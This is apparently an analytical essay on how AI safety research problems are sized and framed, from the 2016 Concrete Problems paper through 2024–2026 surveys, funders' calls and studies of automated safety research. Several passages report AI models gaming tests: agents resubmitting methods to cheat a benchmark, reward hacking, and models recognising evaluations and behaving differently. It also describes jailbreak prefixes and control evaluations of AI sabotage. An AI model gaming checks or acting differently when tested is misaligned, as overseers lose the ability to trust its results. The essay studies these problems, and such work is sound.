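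Safe exploration had the largest literature in 2016, but it has faded most as a heading. Neither the 2021 list nor the 2024 survey has it as a main heading. One likely reason is that LLMs do much of their learning from existing text, where mistakes do no damage. All four models in the 2026 study came close to the maximum score in the gridworld for safe exploration, where an agent navigates an island. They were not learning during the test, though, so their scores show that they recognised danger, but not that they would explore safely in training. When Çağatan and Zhao did train models, the models explored too little and never discovered the safer strategies.

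Some methods proposed for safe exploration may have stayed in use longer than the heading itself. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting an agent explore freely wherever it could recover from its worst action, and POLAR's block on hard-to-reverse actions is based on similar reasoning.

### The case for breadth

Broad headings give people in different fields a shared vocabulary and can help researchers notice what their tests are missing. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applied all five to evolutionary computation, in which programs improve through variation and selection. Reward hacking was already familiar in that field. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving forward, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over in the right direction. Side effects, however, had received little attention. Simulated robots usually lived in worlds that contained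 only walls and the objects they needed for their task, so they had nothing to damage.

Broad problems can also outlast the systems that prompted them. A question about how to improve A2C or Rainbow would interest few researchers today, but they can still test an LLM on the gridworlds with few changes.

Broad problem statements also leave room for methods that nobody has thought of yet. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the agent its reward only some of the time, giving it rougher hints about the right answers, or having a top-level agent delegate to others. Overman and Bayati's later review includes debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, and process supervision, which checks each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its answer. A funder who had asked in 2016 only for proposals on the listed approaches might have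 rejected work on debate and process supervision.

The survival of a name is not strong evidence that the problem stayed the same, because people can change what they mean by the name, as they did with scalable oversight. Reward hacking is more plausibly a single lasting problem, because the robot that closes its eyes and the model that cheats on a test both get a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

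### The case against it

A broad problem has no obvious stopping point. In the research on side effects, each new penalty removed a known bad incentive, and then somebody found another. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they had no complete solution because there might be bad incentives they had not considered. The same would apply to any later method. The final test that Amodei and colleagues proposed, transfer to totally new applications, is also open-ended, since there is always another application to try. Researchers can still measure progress, as in the table of gridworld results, but only on the tests they have thought to include.

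A single heading may also cover work that has little in common. Under negative side effects, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses a lawsuit over Netflix's release of customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. The sushi experiments are also about side effects, but no choice of baseline would have helped Netflix's customers.

Raji and Dobbe mainly object that the five problems leave out important causes of real accidents. They compared three of the problems with actual cases. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was using an unfinished system to collect data on public roads, so the case looks like a failure of safe exploration. The car's software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's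 managers could check on their operators afterwards but rarely did. The official investigators attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

In 2016, the driver in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida could have overridden the car at any time, so the technical safeguard worked. Investigators found that he had relied too heavily on the automation and had not understood its limits.

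The example used for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from being trained on patient records, so it was trained on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations, and the project closed before any doctor used it for a real patient.

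Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study engineering practice and the people a system affects, as well as the designer's intentions. Dobbe returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

Amodei and colleagues could answer that they never claimed to cover all of this. They limited the paper to accidents, and listed privacy and policy as separate subjects on which they strongly supported work. They also warned that a good method for avoiding side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers. They described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, which is close to what Raji and Dobbe want.

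This is a good answer for Netflix, where the harm came from a company's decision to release data. It is weaker for Uber and Tesla, because both crashes were accidents by the paper's own definition. That definition mentions "other machine learning-related implementation errors", but none of the five headings is about them. Someone who looked up the Uber crash under safe exploration would find six approaches. The closest, human oversight, is about which actions a person should check, not whether the person is paying attention. Because the heading seems to fit the crash, a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

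### The four problems of 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted their problems by what people can do about a hazard rather than where it began. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, alignment means steering the system, and systemic safety means reducing the dangers of deployment. A single failure can therefore belong under several headings. A driving system that misreads an unusual stop sign needs more robustness, but a monitor that detected its uncertainty could also prevent a crash.

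Hendrycks and colleagues also argue for keeping problems broad. They accept that simplified problems help research, but warn against concentrating on any one of them. Much of the research on attacks against AI systems had narrowed to one version, in which the attacker may change an input only very slightly. Real attackers have no such limit, and someone who wants to get a picture past a copyright detector can rotate it.

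Their list covers more of what Raji and Dobbe found missing. They discuss how nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers avoid catastrophes, and how competition led Boeing to take shortcuts on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. But the research they propose is still mostly machine learning, such as better anomaly detectors that could warn human operators of hazards. Such a detector might have alerted Uber's managers that a test driver was looking at a phone, but the managers already had a way to find out and seldom used it.

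## Fine-grained problem statements: the 200 questions of 2024

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* divides its subject much more finely than the 2016 paper did. Anwar and colleagues give each of their 18 challenges a self-contained chapter that explains why the challenge matters, reviews earlier work, discusses possible directions, and ends with a numbered list of research questions.

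The survey advises newcomers, its main audience, to read the introduction, skim the three tables that summarize each challenge in a few lines, and then turn to whichever chapter interests them. It also invites readers with no particular interest in safety, because many of the challenges are scientifically interesting in themselves. Someone could therefore choose a question and do good work on it without thinking about what the answer means for safety.

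Anwar and colleagues prioritized challenges that were unambiguous (not speculative), ready for research, and highly relevant to the harms of current and forthcoming LLMs. These criteria could exclude a serious danger because experts still dispute it or because nobody yet knows how to study it. The survey refers readers to other papers for the more speculative risks. It also leaves out several established lines of research, including agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them) and work on systems whose safety can be proved mathematically.

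### How big is a thesis-sized question?

Some questions are about the size of a graduate thesis, the survey's stated unit. Question 18, for example, is how someone with limited resources can choose a few evaluations that give a good picture of an LLM's general abilities. A doctoral student could collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks, look for a small set of benchmarks that predicts scores on the rest, and check the predictions on models left out of the analysis.

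Other entries are large enough for several theses. Question 50 covers how to measure an LLM agent's tendency towards deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. It also covers whether interpretability can explain these behaviours, whether particular training data cause them, and how developers should change training to prevent them. Question 195 covers the merits of five kinds of AI governance and how best to combine them.

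At the other extreme, question 121 is whether an LLM can change course after it has started to comply with a harmful request. This matters because many attacks work by getting the model to begin its answer with something like "Sure, I can help". Anwar and colleagues suggest training a model on conversations in which it begins this way and then refuses. A student could try that in a few months, though finding out whether the fix works against attackers who know about it would take longer.

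The thesis is thus a rough guide to the intended scale, and the number of questions under a heading is a poor measure of the work involved. Anwar and colleagues wrote 34 questions on governance and only six on the risks of LLM agents. Splitting question 50 into its parts would have raised the six to about nine.

### One branch, from category to question

Following a single line of headings to the bottom shows what a reader gains from finer division, and what gets lost on the way.

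The first category is the scientific understanding of LLMs. Engineers can vouch for bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors partly because they understand the physics. Anwar and colleagues argue that LLMs are complex systems too, so testing their behaviour may not be enough to vouch for them. A problem stated this broadly is clearly connected to safety, but it gives a student little idea where to start. The category has seven challenges, some requiring mathematical theory and others experiments.

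The first of the seven is "In-Context Learning (ICL) Is Black-Box". A model can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. People also use this ability to get around a model's safeguards. If researchers do not know how it works, they cannot easily predict what a prompt might make a deployed model do. This gives the student a definite phenomenon to study that is still connected to the safety problem.

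At the next level down, the question is what kind of process in-context learning is. One theory is that the model recognises patterns it learned in training and applies them to the prompt. The other is that it performs mesa-optimisation, or learned optimisation, meaning that training has produced a model that runs its own learning algorithm.

A small example shows what that would involve. Suppose a prompt contains two worked examples, in which an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, and then a new input of 3. A common learning algorithm called gradient descent could find the rule by starting with a multiplier w of 0 and repeatedly adjusting it:

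w ← w + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and outputs in the examples, and η sets the size of each step. With η = 0.1, w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so the prediction for an input of 3 goes from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, approaching 6. If the second theory is right, a transformer does something like this internally while it reads the prompt, and its mesa-objective, the goal of the learned algorithm, is to make the errors on the examples small.

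Transformers can do this in principle. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof by Bai and colleagues (2023) that a transformer with 2L layers can simulate L steps of gradient descent on a small neural network. Bai and colleagues also showed that a single transformer can choose between learning algorithms to suit the task in the prompt. But these results only establish that suitable weights exist, and training on ordinary text may not produce them.

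The question at the bottom of the branch is for which mesa-objectives transformers support mesa-optimisation. It appears in the chapter's text, and the nearest entry in the numbered list is question 3, on the learning algorithms that transformers can implement in context. Researchers disagree even about linear regression, the task of fitting a straight line to data. Some think transformers use gradient descent, and others have found signs of an iterative Newton method, which usually needs fewer steps.

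A student given this question could train a small transformer on thousands of artificial regression problems, record how its predictions improve from layer to layer, and compare that pattern with the one each algorithm would produce. They know what to build and which results would support each algorithm.

These questions have lost most of their original safety motivation. The obvious safety concern about a learned objective is that it might differ from the one the developer intended. In a regression problem, the student chooses the objective and can check it exactly, so there is little room for such a difference. The connection to the original worry about prompts that defeat safeguards is even weaker. To restore it, somebody would have to show that LLMs trained on text use the same algorithm, that it also operates on tasks quite unlike regression, and that it helps explain when a prompt overrides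 safety training. Anwar and colleagues warn that results from current toy settings may not transfer, and their question 4 is about finding settings closer to real language that are still simple enough to study. They also say that turning insights from the whole category into practical recommendations will take additional work.

Depth alone does not cause this loss. Question 5, from the same chapter, is about how far the right prompt can make a fixed model imitate any function. If a suitable prompt always exists, preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. Petrov and colleagues (2024) showed that even a fairly small transformer can have this property, though their construction needs hand-built weights and unrealistically long prompts. The question is as narrow and mathematical as question 3, but a student working on it could easily explain to a security team why the answer matters.

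Questions 3 and 5 differ in how many further results somebody needs before an answer affects a decision about a real system. For question 5, the main missing result is whether ordinary training produces models with the same property. For question 3, several results are missing, and they belong to other people's theses. An agenda could help by listing the missing results next to the question. The survey puts this information in the chapters, and a reader who goes straight to the numbered list will miss most of it.

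### What the survey leaves out

Anwar and colleagues call their survey the most expansive discussion of its subject to date but do not claim it is exhaustive. Apart from speculative risks, the largest omission is AI systems not based on LLMs, such as recommender systems, image generators and robots that learn. They say the safety of these systems is also highly important and ask others to draw up similar lists for them.

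The survey's coverage is also uneven. Its sociotechnical chapters favour problems that research could help to solve, and their discussion of governance mostly concerns the United States, Europe and China. The survey puts social problems in a separate category to make the document easier to navigate, though it acknowledges that this understates how closely they are connected to the technical ones. A newcomer can start with any chapter, but the same arrangement makes it harder to see how the chapters are related.

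The limitations section does not rank the 18 challenges, but it warns that progress in LLMs could make some of them much more critical. This may have happened with agents. The survey describes LLMs as "chiefly being used in search and chat applications", which was reasonable in 2024, but a similar survey written in 2026 would probably include more than six questions about agents.

### Five questions two years later

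Anwar and colleagues expected some of their challenges to disappear as a side effect of better LLMs and others to change form. They also tried to make the list last. Most challenges in the list's first category call for general, qualitative explanations of how LLMs work, which they thought would remain useful longer under rapid progress than precise measurements of current models.

The table compares work from 2026 with five questions from different challenges. These examples are all on subjects that researchers have continued to study, so they cannot be used to estimate what proportion of the whole list has lasted.

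| Question, in brief | Challenge | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 13. How can evaluators tell a lack of ability from a failure of alignment? | Capabilities | Answerable for some single tasks, open in general |
| 49. How can agents cope with incomplete instructions and act more cautiously? | LLM agents | Open, with candidate methods |
| 63. What are the best measures of performance and safety in realistic use? | Safety-performance trade-offs | Open |
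| 90. How can evaluators uncover faults that a model has learned to hide through training? | Evaluation | Overtaken by a broader problem |
| 204. How can developers share good practices, and how can these become binding standards? | Governance | Open, and now split into smaller problems |

The gridworld tests by Çağatan and Zhao illustrate question 13. A clearer instruction greatly improved Qwen3-235B-Instruct's result in the boat race, so its first attempts did not show what it could do. Anwar and colleagues count a failure to understand what people want as an alignment failure, so the poor first result fits their definition even if the model had simply misread the task. GPT-5-mini's mistakes about its position near the lava look more like a lack of ability. Evaluators can make such distinctions case by case when the task is simple and they know what a good attempt looks like, but they have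 no procedure that works for every benchmark.

Researchers have made practical proposals for addressing Question 49. The chapter on agents suggests adapting Turner's side-effects penalty to LLMs, much as Overman and Bayati did in 2026, and the POLAR guard uses a different approach. Çağatan and Zhao tested LLMs without any such protection in the room with the box, so the poor results show that the problem persists by default but don't show that the proposed remedies fail.

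The performance measures mentioned in question 63 have changed since 2024. The survey discusses Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. METR's time horizons are closer to real work, but reward hacking can make them unreliable, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. That safety problem had to be resolved before the better measure could be meaningful, and question 63 remains as open as it was in 2024.

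Question 90 has aged the most, because as written it covers only part of the current problem. In 2024 the concern was that developers train their models to avoid bad behaviour in simple, familiar tests, and that the behaviour persists elsewhere. One suggested remedy was to have the model adopt a persona, since ChatGPT showed strong stereotypes when it did so, despite appearing unbiased in simpler settings. Evaluators now also face models that can recognise tests, such as Claude 4.6. Such a model may behave differently in a test even if nobody trained it to hide anything, and it might recognise an odd persona as a test too.

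Question 204 was treated as material for a single dissertation, but it overlaps with a good part of the open problems in Ziosi and colleagues' agenda. This suggests that the question was far larger than a thesis. It doesn't prove that the subject has grown, because the two lists have different authors and purposes.

None of the five questions has a final answer, which could make the list look more durable than it is. Four begin with "how can" and the other asks for the best metrics, so it is unclear what would settle them. By contrast, a proof would settle the part of Question 46 about a programming language as expressive as a transformer. Questions tied to particular models can also become dated. Question 48 uses the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as its example, and few students would now want to write a thesis about either model. The broader headings have remained useful so far, and O'Brien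 and colleagues based most of their initial categories on them in 2025.

### Other long lists

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published a list of 200 problems for newcomers in 2022. It covers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the step-by-step computations inside a neural network, much as an engineer might take apart an unfamiliar machine. Nanda graded each problem by difficulty, with rough estimates of the time it would take:

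- A: a good first problem, which a beginner with some preparation could finish in a few days to two weeks.
- B: a substantial project that a beginner could still attempt, probably lasting at least several weeks.
- C: a harder or vaguer problem, perhaps enough for an internship of two or three months.
- D: an ambitious idea that the researcher would first have to turn into a project.

Some problems have a difficulty range, such as B to C, because they come in an easy and a hard version. Stars mark the problems Nanda found most exciting. A typical problem is to work out how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers.

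A newcomer learns more from these grades than from a single standard size. A student with one free summer has too little time for most thesis topics, but has a fair chance of finishing a B or C problem from Nanda's list. In the advice that comes with the problems, Nanda also told beginners to be happy if their project failed and they learned a lot from it. By that measure, a problem can be worth working on even if its answer has little value to anyone else.

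The list shares the main weakness of the in-context-learning branch, which is that its problems are far from the goals behind them. Nanda studied interpretability partly to learn whether a model is being helpful or deceiving its users, and explaining how a transformer does sums is a long way from that. The post *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* puts all the problems in one table, so that people can scan them, sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. The table is much easier to use than a long series of posts, but it leaves out most of the explanation of why each area matters.

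Nanda's list also dated quickly. In July 2024 Nanda stopped recommending it as a source of problems, partly because it did not mention sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the most interesting areas in the field. These auxiliary networks break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anwar and colleagues do discuss them in the 2024 survey, and point out that they can be orders of magnitude larger than the model they are meant to explain.

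Nanda later co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which reviews the whole field and discusses the problems it might benefit from prioritising. It describes three kinds of work: improving the methods, conceptually and practically; finding out how best to apply them to particular goals; and dealing with sociotechnical challenges. A research director or funder can use this to see where effort is needed, but a beginner would still have to find a project within one of these areas, which is the step that Nanda's grades were meant to make easier.

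Several of the 2024 survey's governance questions need technical skills. Question 210, for instance, is how to verify that a developer trained a model only on the data it claims to have used, and question 206 is how to check whether a developer followed particular practices. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) is entirely about this kind of problem. Five of its 33 authors also worked on the survey, so the two documents are better seen as related work than as independent judgements that these problems matter.

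## Actionability: what a reader can do with a problem of a given size

Whether a problem is actionable depends on the reader as well as the problem. Neel Nanda and Anwar et al. wrote their lists mainly for newcomers, who need problems they can start on and finish. A grantmaker or a minister might find nothing in the same lists to act on.

A problem statement is actionable for a particular reader if they could name a first step within their powers, say roughly what resources it would take, and describe a result that would count as success. The same wording can be actionable for one reader but not another.

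### One problem at four sizes

Students, funders, companies and governments have reasons to care about detecting deception in AI models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. The table gives four versions of the detection problem. The first two are based on an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide, and the other two are illustrations.

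| Reader | Question | First step | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a year | Does a lie detector trained on some kinds of lie recognise others? | Collect several sets of lies from an open model and train a detector on some of them | The detector beats simpler methods on the remaining sets |
| Funder with $10 million | Which detection methods would help people oversee AI agents doing real work? | Invite proposals and publish minimum standards for them | At least one method proves useful in a realistic setting |
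| AI company | Is the model we plan to release deceiving its testers? | Run a detector on internal use, with some known lies mixed in | It catches the known lies and raises few enough false alarms to investigate |
| Government | What evidence of honesty should a company provide before release? | Draft a standard and try it out on existing models | Independent testers reach the same verdict on the same model |

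The student would probably use a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity inside a neural network. One set of lies could come from models that repeat a false statement when challenged, and another from games in which players deceive each other. Open Philanthropy requires a comparison with strong alternatives. If the student has plenty of labelled examples, for instance, the probe has to be compared with a version of the model given extra training on the same labels. A probe that performs worse can still be useful if adding it to the other method improves the results.

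Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that, as far as it knew, probes had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight. A funder can adopt the goal of making probes useful for oversight of this kind and leave the methods, including the type of probe, to applicants.

A result the student could publish as a success may be no use to the company. Suppose the company checks a million conversations a day, of which ten involve deception. A detector catches nine of them and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of the honest conversations. Staff would have to look through about 1,000 false alarms a day to find nine real cases, so the company would need another way to sort the alarms before anyone could act on them.

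A student could write a reasonable law thesis on the government's version of the problem, but could not require companies to do anything. Officials could easily fund the student's experiment, but they could not decide what to demand from developers based on a result about one open model.

### The argument for small problems

None of the four versions is best for everyone, but many people would still expect smaller problems to be easier to act on. Their argument has three premises:

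1. To act on a problem, a person needs a next step and a test of success.
2. Smaller problem statements supply both more often than larger ones do.
3. Progress on the parts of a problem is progress on the whole.

If all three were true, authors of agendas should keep splitting their entries until each one is small enough for somebody to start on.

People sometimes act without a test of success. One of Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas is "new moonshots", meaning entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Nobody can yet try such a method on the systems it is for. Open Philanthropy still expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, which give a researcher time to turn an idea into a full proposal. Because it could not judge the result, it relied partly on the applicant's record, and required previous progress in a difficult field with limited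 feedback.

Expert judgement can therefore replace a test, but only for a reader who has access to the experts. Open Philanthropy warned that it might be unable to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones in the moonshots area and two others. A funder with different staff might find the same three areas easier to act on. A problem without a next step is harder to act on than one without a test. Even a planning grant has a next step, which is to write the plan.

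### Small questions without an agreed test

Narrowing a problem often produces a test. "Make language models follow their developers' rules" has no obvious end point. One of the guide's example projects is to make a model that never helps users build bombs, using a published definition of what counts as help. A researcher can start on this right away, and other people can attack the resulting model to see whether it fails.

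But the guide also has very small questions that nobody would know how to settle. One, about a single attitude in a single model, is whether it makes sense to say that Claude 3 Opus, an LLM from Anthropic, cares about animal welfare. A researcher could count how often the model brings up animals, check whether it gives up some other goal for their sake, or test whether the concern persists when the wording of the prompt changes. The results might conflict, and researchers would then have to decide what "cares" means before they could say which measure was right.

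Research on unlearning, the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a model, had a similar difficulty. If a model stops answering questions about a virus, it may have lost the information or only learned not to mention it. Open Philanthropy chose a strict test to distinguish the two, in which an opposing team gets the model's weights and some of the removed facts, and tries by any means to make the model recall the others. For example, the developer might remove 100 unrelated facts and give the team 80 of them. If further training on those 80 brings back the other 20, the 20 must still have been in the weights, because the team never supplied them.

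According to Open Philanthropy, existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information, though some had done better on more lenient tests. The question was already narrow, but researchers still had to design the strict test, which the funder then made a condition of funding.

The student's project on lie detection has the same weakness. A model can say something false because it is mistaken, so a probe that responds to any false statement does not detect lies. To tell whether the probe works, the student needs independent evidence of what the model believed. Two students could start from the same problem statement, use different evidence, and disagree about whether they had succeeded.

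Splitting a problem often makes authors say what they would accept as an answer, so small entries probably have tests more often than large ones. But an author can also add a test to a broad entry without narrowing it.

### When the parts do not add up

Researchers may choose parts of a problem because those parts are easy. UK AISI's alignment team argues in its research agenda that this already happens in AI safety. It is hard to tell which problems are most critical to solve next, so people work on those that are theoretically appealing or easy to study by experiment, and neglect other areas that matter to the safety of the whole system. An agenda with 200 small entries could make this worse if newcomers all pick the ones with the clearest instructions.

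Parts of a problem can also depend on one another, and some may be worth nothing until others are finished. Chen and colleagues point out that a method which reduces one kind of bad behaviour can increase another. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 work on ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, and rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best method scored 65% on a combined safety audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. If ten teams had each fixed one failure separately, their methods might not have worked in combination.

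The most serious objection to dividing a problem into parts is that the parts may leave out whatever makes the whole problem hard. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) suggests how this could happen. Most of the techniques that might make early advanced AI safe rely on the assumptions that the AI cannot completely outsmart people and is too short-sighted to pursue goals far removed from its training. A lie detector could pass every test on current models and still fail on a system for which those assumptions are false.

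Defenders of small problems can reply that broad problems also stall when nobody divides them. Open Philanthropy's comments on its broadest areas support this. It describes research on the nature of agency and intelligence as having an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and says that progress in understanding agency has been extremely difficult and has had little connection to real AI systems. It also says that work on moonshots has not made clear progress.

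These are the views of one funder, which admits that it may lack the expertise to assess proposals in these areas. Slow progress is also hard to distinguish from no progress. Open Philanthropy notes that fundamental research in any field can take decades to produce usable techniques. If funders discourage applications on broad problems, fewer people will work on them, and the problems are likely to advance more slowly for that reason alone.

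The reply gives a good reason to divide broad problems, but it does not show that any particular set of parts is sufficient. The UK AISI team recommends sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, to show how the parts fit together. People with different expertise could then work on many of the parts at once.

A safety case about deception might begin with the claim that a company would notice if its model lied about its own work. That claim would depend on several smaller ones: that the detector catches nearly all lies in tests, that the tests resemble real use, that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test, and that staff respond to alarms. If the model does behave differently in tests it recognises, raising the detector's score from 95% to 99% would be little evidence that the company was safe. A student would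 not learn this from the entry on detectors alone, but after seeing the sketch of the safety case might choose to work on test recognition instead.

### How two funders set the size

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 call, and said it could spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. Grants would usually be $50,000 to $5 million, so $40 million could cover eight of the largest or 800 of the smallest. Projects would typically last six months to two years. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide on full proposals within roughly two months of application.

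Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas with a star, as favourites, and three with a dagger. It said it had favoured areas its evaluators knew well, and it did not present the list as an objective ranking. It also said it expected to fund some projects outside the 21 areas.

Most of the entries describe the same problem at more than one size. Each typically begins with a reason for caring about the area, then gives conditions that a proposal must meet, features that would be welcome, and examples of projects. The entry on control evaluations, for instance, is about whether an AI system trying to sabotage its developers would succeed despite their precautions. A proposal has to include realistic tasks, a team that sets up the precautions, and another team that controls the AI's attempts at sabotage. One suggested project is to find out how well human auditing works as a precaution.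 A funder can use the broad problem at the start of the entry to divide its budget, and a student can choose from the projects at the end.

Open Philanthropy's conditions for the narrower areas are mostly about the experiment. In the two broadest areas, moonshots and conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, it could not specify what a good result would look like, so the conditions are largely about the applicants. They need a record of progress in difficult fields or of clear writing on complex subjects.

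The Alignment Project, UK AISI's international fund, starts with the two even broader challenges of preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions and designing systems that do not attempt them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* then covers narrower research areas, including information theory, in a series of posts.

UK AISI says that many of its alignment questions are about scalable oversight and debate, and that it wants to bring other areas up to a similar level of detail. The agenda is therefore more useful to a researcher who works on debate than to one in a neighbouring area, for reasons unrelated to how hard or important the two areas are. UK AISI also welcomes projects that do not match any of its listed problems and refers applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

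Grants from the fund typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. UK AISI later reported that the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, much more than the "over £15 million" in its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The average grant was roughly £450,000, which would pay for a small team for a year or two. No project of that size could resolve either of the two challenges, so the fund relies on applicants to narrow each one to something they can finish.

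These grant amounts don't measure the size of the questions they fund. A team could spend £450,000 on one narrow experiment that needs a lot of computing power, or on two years of theory about a very general question.

### AI agents and ten specified failures

AI agents can now do some research, and recent studies give an idea of which problems they can act on. Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, had agents look for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). These problems are broad, but the researchers gave each one a precise test.

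For every failure they chose between three and five benchmarks. They measured a method's success on a benchmark b by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

If a model starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so agents could not do well by improving on the easy benchmarks alone. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and makes no progress on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1/3.

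Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. They tested each method by training a small open model for up to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the outcome and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. The agents could not see a further benchmark for each failure.

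The top method improved the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained model in nearly all open-ended audits. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A problem can be so narrow that solving it has little effect on the behaviour it was supposed to represent.

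Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also gave the human ideas to 30 new groups of agents as starting points, and these groups did about as well as 30 others that chose their own direction.

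An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. But people had already done much of the work of making the problems actionable by picking the failures, finding several benchmarks for each and checking that the benchmarks worked. Chen and colleagues chose this kind of problem partly because success is measurable. In scalable oversight, by contrast, they note that it is hard to tell whether a method has worked. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated research could be dangerous on problems where success is hard to judge, because people may not notice the agents' mistakes.

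A precise test also gives agents something to cheat on. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would give it a better score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

### AI agents and open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on two questions that had no such test. Each question came from a different paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. Those researchers had spent months thinking about the same questions.

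One question was whether an LLM's personality consists of separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing its weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and it may be a long time before anyone knows the right answers. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed in harmless ways.

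For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional compute credits, and web access to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The original authors then reviewed both papers and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly all the technical faults themselves. Their first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches, but they dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. The agent working on personality had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and eventually wrote a paper claiming that no alarm of the desired kind was possible. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

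More resources would probably not have helped much, since both agents finished with over half of their model credits unspent. The agents could also ask other AI systems for reviews, and many of these reviews identified the same faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

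Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To let others check their interpretation, they published the reviews and as much of the agents' records as they could while one of the original papers was still private.

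Feedback is a more likely explanation than problem size for the agents' different results in the two studies. The agents working on deception received a score after each attempt and succeeded, while the agents working on the alarm had to judge their own progress and failed. Deception was also the larger problem by coverage, because it can occur in any LLM, whereas the alarm was for one family of models that work with tables.

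Someone could turn part of the alarm problem into a benchmark by collecting harmful and harmless changes in data and counting how often an alarm classifies them correctly. But the full problem also includes giving a theoretical justification and explaining why the method suits this family of models better than others, and a benchmark score would cover neither. Agents might do much better on the benchmark than on the full problem because the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest work.

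The studies also used different standards for success. Chen and colleagues counted any clear improvement over an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues required a publishable paper. The agents had different software, and the research on deception produced many methods, from which the researchers could pick the best. Researchers could separate the effect of size from the effect of having a test by writing a broad and a narrow version of the same problem, each with and without a benchmark, and giving all four versions to the same agents with the same budget and reviewers.

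### The automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. The definition includes a task size, but it also requires someone to specify the task and remain available to supervise.

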